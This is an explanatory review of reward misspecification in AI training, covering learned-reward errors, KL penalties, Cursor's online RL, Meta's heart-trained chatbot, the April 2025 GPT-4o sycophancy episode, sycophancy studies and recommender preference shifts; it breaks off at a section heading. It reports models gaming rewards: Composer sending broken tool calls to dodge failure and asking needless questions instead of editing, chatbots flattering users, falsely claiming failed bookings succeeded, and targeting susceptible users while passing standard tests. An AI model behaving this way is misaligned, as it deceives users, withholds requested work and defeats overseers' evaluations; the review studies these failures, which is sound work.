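Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of value into reward has this effect if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach again. They also show how the mixing comes about. In standard reward learning, people choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the choice model assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also judge a clip by where it seems to be heading. If they compare single steps this way, the learned reward matches value exactly, apart from a constant.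 The error comes from the choice model, and more data cannot correct it, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that completes the level. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues that climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because its learned reward function gave points for being close to success.

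They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as hand-washing, for a minute at first and then for longer. A system that has learned to reward these short successes could keep producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming. A video service could make the same mistake with someone learning to fix a tap, who no longer needs tutorials once the tap works.

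The therapist example is hypothetical, and the main theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems. They expect problems mainly where the goal is hard to reach repeatedly but a step towards it is easy to repeat. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, a choice model that learns reward and value separately from the same comparisons. But separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and in the three-state example a small remaining error is enough to cause the same failure.

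### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers usually restrain a language model by penalising it for moving away from a version they trust. The model is trained to maximise:

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the trusted model

A larger λ keeps the language model closer. The idea is that the reward model is most reliable for answers like those it learned from, so the language model should not stray far from them.

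Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, developers can gain as much true value as they like by relaxing the KL penalty. But with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an enormous reward while barely diverging from the trusted model. Suppose the trusted model gives a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A new model that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.006. Choosing the better of two ordinary answers every time would produce about thirty times as much divergence and, with normally distributed scores, raise the average by only 0.56.

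The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem vulnerable to this. The highest-scoring text their search found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13, while adding less than 0.03 to the average reward. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

The penalty can also measure the wrong kind of distance. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that comparing a system's actions with those of the trusted policy can be ineffective, and proposed comparing the situations each brings about. A heating controller might act exactly as before on every day of the year except one, when it turns off the frost protection before a cold week. Its actions would hardly have changed, but the pipes would burst. Kwa and colleagues add that heavy-tailed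 errors can also defeat a KL penalty that compares situations.

Even where the penalty works as intended, it may have little more effect than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that models trained with and without it had the same gold score at the same distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful only when developers choose the right strength. They cannot find that strength from the proxy score, which keeps rising after true value has begun to fall, so they need fresh human judgements to find where true value peaks.

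Collecting new judgements during optimisation can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. They assume that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances from each round simply add up, but they did not test either assumption.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that far more capable systems will need a different kind of restraint. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and pursues a fixed proxy for good outcomes. A robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to achieve it. They give conditions under which almost any such proxy leads to catastrophe once the agent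 is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

These conditions are very different from those of a home screen with ten slots, and the argument holds only if nobody revises the proxy once things start to go wrong. A company that can still change its proxy or switch the system off has a remedy that the agent's designer lacks, if it notices the problem in time.

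## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on user reactions

A company that trains a language model on its users' reactions has many chances to notice a bad proxy. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, can release a retrained assistant every five hours and see how programmers respond. The reactions also come from the people the product is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who worked on Meta's chatbot, argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators following written guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

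But the company can learn from users only what users notice. A programmer soon finds out if her code doesn't run. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister may never find out that its answer was bad, and may have liked it for the same reason it was bad.

### What each reaction leaves out

To train on a user's reaction, the company assigns it a number. The company can use that number directly as a reward or train a reward model to predict the reaction.

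| Reaction | How the company may read it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer was good or bad | Mistakes the user could not see, and what happened when she followed the advice |
| Heart | The answer pleased her | Whether it was true, and whether she was just being polite |
| Accepted code suggestion | The suggestion was right | Whether the code works, and whether she deleted it later |
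| Code that stays in the project | The edit was useful | Whether anybody checked it |
| Continued conversation | She wants more | Whether she is enjoying herself or still has no answer |

Most people don't react. Users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to about one message in a thousand, so the company also has to decide how to interpret messages that get no reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source experiment with code completion in which a suggestion counts as rejected unless the programmer presses Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends eleven seconds reading the suggestion carefully, or who types the same code herself, is therefore recorded as disliking it.

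### Coding assistants and the reward for doing nothing

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns her response into a reward. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if she has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can award 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average:

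0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises reward makes no suggestion the rest of the time. The training method varies the model's behaviour slightly and makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. It requires reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions often.

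The numbers rest on a judgement that an unwanted suggestion does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good, which Cursor could not have learned from presses of the Tab key. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. That looks like an improvement, provided the accepted code was as good.

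Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar approach for Composer, a Cursor model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the retrained version's edits stayed in the project 2.28 per cent more often and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, according to the company's own figures.

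The training also produced two unwanted behaviours. Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, for example to open a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained a broken call. Composer learned to send a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure −1. If a task has a 30 per cent chance of success, Composer scores −0.4 on average by trying it and 0 by sending a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

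The other problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and the reward did not penalize it for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions, because requests can be ambiguous. But the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

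Doing nothing also scores zero in Tab, but Cursor intended that, since a good autocomplete tool should make no suggestion when its confidence is low. In Composer, scoring inaction at zero let the model avoid work that users had asked for.

Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues expect more of it in live training than in simulations, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores reactions. They also think hacks are less likely to succeed in live training, because people with work to do will object, and their objections effectively serve as bug reports. This is plausible when a hack gives users less than they asked for, but not when users enjoy the hack.

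### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn more hearts. They chose hearts because they are clearly positive, common enough to learn from and associated with people coming back. If the share of messages a new user hearted on her first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she was still using the chatbot in her second week were 8 per cent higher. This doesn't show that earning hearts makes users return, because people who already like the chatbot may both send hearts and return.

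The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Its scores for ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts correlated strongly (0.95) with the changes in hearts from real users. But the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom heart a refusal.

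They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to hearts alongside helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and kept saying goodbye. Both heart-trained versions had a more cheerful tone than the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

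Han and colleagues write that training raised hearts by up to 28 per cent while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28 per cent rise lost 16 per cent of its helpfulness score. They prefer the middle version, in which they saw no repetitive goodbyes, although it used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. Hearts are so rare that a 28 per cent increase means only about 28 more for every 100,000 responses.

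A company that wants people to keep chatting would not want to encourage goodbyes, as this training did by accident. Han and colleagues list continued conversation as another signal that companies could use. Rewarding it might have discouraged goodbyes and produced a chatbot that kept asking questions to stop people leaving.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

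OpenAI scores answers during training with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a made-up example of how this can happen, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

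| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each shift 0.2 of the weight to ratings would pass a test separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win. OpenAI does not give its real weights or show how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback.

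OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some of the experts who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over its experts and released the update.

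The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used ChatGPT. If flattery got undeserved thumbs-up ratings in training, it would have got them in the test too.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

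OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The sycophancy tests and the new grounds for blocking a release address what went wrong most directly, because they let OpenAI overrule user ratings with other evidence. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period will help only if people eventually tire of flattery.

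### Treating susceptible users differently

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models that behaved well with most users and harmfully with a few. Such a model is harder to catch than one that flatters everyone, because any user can see the flattery.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used other language models to play its users. The simulated users rated the model's answers. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the process with the new version. At first, all the users gave ratings that rewarded some kind of bad behaviour, and the model learned that behaviour within a few rounds.

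| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a harmful act | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
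| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

Not all real people would rate answers this way, and many would give a therapist a better rating for telling them a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy setting susceptible. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

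As a simplified example, suppose 2 per cent of users approve only of harmful answers and 98 per cent approve only of sound ones. A model that gives everyone sound answers gets 98 per cent approval. One that gives everyone harmful answers gets 2 per cent, and one that tells the two groups apart and gives each the answers it approves of gets 100 per cent. Training therefore favours the last model, but a company watching average approval would see an improvement of only 2 percentage points over giving everyone sound answers.

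The model could use background information about each user to tell the groups apart. The researchers had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the researchers got the same result when they left that description out.

The researchers tried two main remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this achieved little even when the examples made up 75 per cent of it. They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped but sometimes made the problem harder to see. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead asked people whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

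Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behaviour. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as it had before training, because the tests contained none of the cues that set off its harmful answers. Adding safe examples improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful answer as good for the user.

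These results all came from simulated conversations of one or two exchanges. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic, and the largest model in which they found similar behaviour had 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that ordinary training on ratings can produce a model that targets particular people, but they don't show that any commercial chatbot does this. They also make it hard to trust average ratings and standard tests as proof that a chatbot doesn't target people.

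They also suggest how memory and personalisation could make sycophancy worse. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations has the kind of information it would need to target that user. OpenAI gives limited evidence on this in its second account of the GPT-4o episode, reporting that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.

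In its first account, OpenAI offers custom instructions and a choice of personalities as part of the solution. This kind of personalisation lets a user state a preference, such as for blunt answers, whereas a profile drawn from her past conversations may record that she reacts well to praise.

### How agreeable recent models are

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 widely used models on requests for personal advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models said the writer was not in 51 per cent of cases on average. In a later version, published under the same title in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that across their tests the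 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies, so they are probably franker than a friend's would be.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They ran it with no special instructions and with three different system prompts, which told it to put accuracy first, flatter gently or flatter strongly. The table leaves out the gentle flattery prompt.

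| Measure | Told to be accurate | No instructions | Told to flatter strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated view, on one set of two-option questions | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Validates the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% |
| Takes the writer's side in both versions of the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly pushes a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
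| Correct on general knowledge questions without pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50 per cent in the first row. The instructions changed how readily the model abandoned a correct answer, but the last row shows that they hardly changed what it could answer.

The model's feedback on other people's work was just as lopsided. When a user said she really liked a poem or an argument, the version without instructions gave more positive feedback than it otherwise would in 94.7 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. Even the version told to be accurate did so in 65.2 per cent.

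A year after the GPT-4o episode, at least one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, was still noticeably sycophantic by default. But it is a small model, and Naveed and Fain used the newer GPT-5.6-Sol only to grade emails that people wrote in another part of their research. Their results also show that a paragraph of instructions can remove much of the sycophancy, which raises the question of why a company would not just add one.

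### What flattery does to people, and how they rate it

Part of the answer is that users may not like the result. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss with one of the versions three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, people rated the accurate version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. They also found the accurate version less respectful, although it had been instructed to be polite. They did not rate the version instructed to flatter significantly higher than the one without instructions, perhaps because the model was already agreeable enough.

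According to Naveed and Fain, an international survey by Coelho and Hale found that people mention truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they want from AI. That is a stated preference, and ratings given after a conversation seem to conflict with it. But nobody in the study chose a false answer over a true one. The researchers measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, and the accurate version may also have been colder. A warmer model that still disagreed with users might have been rated higher.

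Cheng and colleagues studied how flattery affects people's judgement. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One chatbot was sycophantic and, for realism, affirmed people about as often as commercial chatbots do. The other took the user's side less readily.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9 per cent better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An exploratory analysis suggests they were less willing to make amends partly because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

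The experiment measured what people intended, not whether they apologised, and nobody could check who had been at fault. In another experiment, 804 people judged invented conflicts while imagining themselves as the person the community had already blamed. The effects on both judgements were larger. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that a single flattering conversation can change how people see a dispute, and that people reward the chatbot for it.

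Flattery from a chatbot does not always affect the quality of users' work. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with a chatbot's advice. Those advised by the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those advised by the version without instructions, but an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails were short complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, and these tasks may have been too easy for honest criticism to matter much.

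People can recognise sycophancy when they look for it, but they are much worse at noticing it while they are working. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The vast majority could not tell them apart and rated both highly. One participant said that if you are stuck in your own head, "you are following down the same path and don't notice". A company could therefore get very different results depending on whether it asks users if a chatbot agreed with them too readily or if it helped them.

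Some users object to sycophancy without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in about 9.46 per cent of the online discussions it analysed. Some people worried that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts, and some lost confidence in their own work when they realised the chatbot's praise meant little. Others valued the support and used ChatGPT as an accessible substitute for therapy.

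A thumbs-up may accurately record that a chatbot comforted a user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but the study found no increase in their intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives, which are benefits that support from another person typically brings.

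## Systems that change the preferences they learn

A *preference shift* is a change the system causes in what a user wants. For example, if people who confide in a flattering chatbot come to prefer it to their friends, the company will record a preference that its product helped create. Such a shift can be good, since teachers and friends also change what people want. But a company that measures success by engagement can gain from a shift even if the user doesn't.

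### When changing the user pays

Suppose a subscriber finishes 60 per cent of the documentaries that a video service recommends and 40 per cent of the celebrity gossip videos. But after ten evenings of gossip, she acquires a taste for it and finishes 80 per cent of the gossip videos from then on. The table shows the expected number of videos she finishes if the service recommends one each evening.

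| Evenings counted | Documentaries only | Gossip only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 60 | 76 |

Suppose a viewer prefers documentaries but would watch more if she came to prefer gossip shows. A system that maximises tonight's viewing recommends a documentary, while one that maximises viewing over 100 evenings recommends gossip, although nobody told it to change her taste. Changing a user's taste can increase viewing because the service has more content of the new kind, because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones, or because the user becomes easier to predict.

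*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the change raises the best average reward available in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it. The proof assumes that the system scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, as a recommender does when it counts clicks.

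Planning only one step ahead removes this reason to change people, but the system can still change them by accident. If the subscriber had finished 65 per cent of the gossip from the start, a one-step system would have recommended it every evening and given her the new taste anyway. A one-step system also ignores later harm. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a one-step system keeps choosing it, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

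### Predicting and penalising shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that companies predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. They tested this on simulated users, because researchers can't directly observe real people's preferences to check the predictions.

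In the simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users start near 130°. The recommender decides what mix of content to show, and the user picks each item with a probability proportional to:

share of the screen × exp(β × match)

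Here β, which sets how consistently the user chooses, depends on her preferences. It peaks at 1 when they are at 80° and at 4 when they are at 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement from users whose preferences are near 270°. After each choice, her preferences drift towards those that would suit the content she expects to see next, and she expects more of what fills the current screen.

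A company would not know these rules. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network only on data a company would have, 7,500 records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users picked. The network estimates a user's next preferences from her history. An assumed choice model then predicts her choice from that estimate, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose what to show, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added both to the history and repeated these steps many times.

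The network estimated preferences nearly as well as a method that used the true rules, even when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong. Larger errors in that model made the estimates worse.

The researchers then needed a way to recognise a bad shift. They did not try to define one. They listed some shifts that they were willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and treated distance from these as a warning. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the path her preferences would take under a recommender that shows random content, a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. For each item she picks, the distance is:

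match with her current preferences − match with her baseline preferences

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preferences from 130° to 270°, and she picks an item at 270°. The item matches her current preferences perfectly but would have scored −0.77 under her initial ones, so the distance from her initial preferences is 1.77. If random content would have moved her preferences to 80°, the distance from that baseline is 1.98.

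The penalised recommender maximises engagement minus a multiple of each distance. The researchers gave equal weight to how well her choices match her current, initial and random-baseline preferences, which is equivalent to setting both multiples to one third. The table gives the three scores for each recommender, totalled over each run and averaged across 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random baseline | Sum |
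|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender gathered users in one small part of the circle, far from where they began. The one-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalised long-term recommender got 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised one. It got only about 8 per cent less than the one-step recommender.

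Those recommenders trained on the true simulated users. When the researchers instead trained long-term recommenders on the network's imitation of those users, the penalised version still came out far ahead, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised version, the one that most needed a warning, was 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

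The penalised recommender's high sum is weak evidence that it treats people better, because its training maximised that same sum. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would benefit the recommender, which may not be true of every real service. The simulated users have to pick something from every screen, but real people can leave, and their preferences also depend on what they believe about the world. Half of the training data came from a recommender that usually showed the same content as the random baseline. A company that has never shown people random content would find that baseline harder to predict. A real user's "initial" preferences may also already reflect years of earlier recommendations.

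The simulation shows that the method can work if preferences change roughly as the researchers assumed, but it can't show how strongly real recommenders shift preferences or whether people would be better off near either baseline.

### Whose preferences should count

Using a user's initial preferences as the baseline gives what they used to want priority over what they want now. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any choice of baseline is defensible. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either break its earlier promise to her or overrule what she wants now.

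The question is harder when the system causes the change. In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees gives him −100 points of satisfaction. It also turns him into a believer who gets +100 points from each one after that. The total after three is +100, so a system that plans at least three theories ahead and adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him. The original Bob would object to showing them even to his converted self, who would always want to see them.

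The numbers don't justify siding with the original Bob, although most readers will. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, a child might hate her first piano lesson and love all the later ones.

They compare eight rules for judging what a system does:

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
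| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that people approve of afterwards |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Her current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
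| Her current ones, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those she could come to have, which must each find the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Judging a system by the person's final preferences resembles the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, which can reward flattery for the same reason. Judging it by their initial preferences can also lead it to change the person, although this seems safer because changing their mind cannot change the score. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he later judges this to be a loss of 10 points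 a turn.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as teaching her something she will always be glad to know. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because his two selves disagree completely.

These examples are tiny and their numbers are invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Better data would not remove the difficulty, because the designer in these examples already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of whose wishes count still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

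### What people want to want

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a preference about one's own preferences, or *meta-preference*. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a designer needs to know users' meta-preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, just as the addict in Frankfurt's essay wishes he didn't want the drug. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out.

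A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would move his preferences away from where they started, and probably from where random recipes would have taken them. The safe-shift penalty would discourage this, even though he would welcome the result. Ashton and Franklin object to the penalty because it measures how far a person's preferences have moved, but not whether the person wanted them to move.

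People also care how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to develop a taste for opera by going to performances but object if a company engineers the same taste without asking her. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film before they watch it. A service could also tell a user what it has inferred, for instance that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and treat that inference as an anomaly if she disagrees.

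To ask her first, the company must predict how each recommendation will affect her, and Carroll and colleagues' network did this only for simulated users. Some people also can't say whether they would want a taste for something they have never encountered. A recommender might change the meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin argue that these are more stable than ordinary preferences, though something like a chronic illness can alter them, and leave open how easily a recommender could. Once converted, Bob would probably be glad of it, so the company would have to ask him beforehand.

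Their case is convincing where the task is to tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, but the penalty can still be useful. A company that knows nothing about its users' meta-preferences could prevent some bad shifts by limiting all large ones, though this would also keep a few people from learning to like mushrooms.

### Experiments on political opinion

How urgent this is depends on how much recommenders change people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, participants gave their views on gun control or the minimum wage and about a week later used a site that looked like YouTube. They watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. The researchers took the videos and recommendations from YouTube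 and changed the mix. A balanced version offered two videos from each side, while a slanted version offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

The slant changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals, and 12 points lower among conservatives, than with balanced recommendations. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, and compared the two versions for four groups in each experiment. Only two of the twelve comparisons showed a significant effect on opinion. Both were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted version moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05. On gun control, even a change of 0.04 would be equivalent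 to 16 per cent of people moving one step on every five-point question.

A single session was long enough to change some opinions about gun control. Moderates' opinions depended on whether the first video they saw was liberal or conservative, and this effect was two or three times as large as the smallest effect of slant that the experiments could reliably detect. The average session lasted 23 minutes, much longer than in most experiments on persuasion.

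The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues had to build such sequences themselves because, in their YouTube data, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. In all four experiments, they found none of the substantial effects that popular accounts of radicalisation predict. They stress that they cannot rule out effects of months of viewing, effects on a few vulnerable people, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm.

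Their results are good evidence against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise people in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about the incentive to shift preferences. The slanted recommendations followed a fixed rule, whereas a system optimising for the long term might search through many sequences of content and find the ones that change people most profitably. The experiments also measured policy opinions, and a person could come to want far more political videos without changing her mind about the minimum wage.

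Longer experiments have found some changes in attitudes. In the seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some current issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the researchers switched it off. If so, restoring the chronological feed doesn't undo the algorithm's effect on users. These results, along with the small fall in party hostility that Stray and colleagues found, suggest that feeds can change political attitudes. However, the average effects seem modest, and neither experiment shows that these changes improved the performance of a platform's algorithm.

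### Experiments and models of taste

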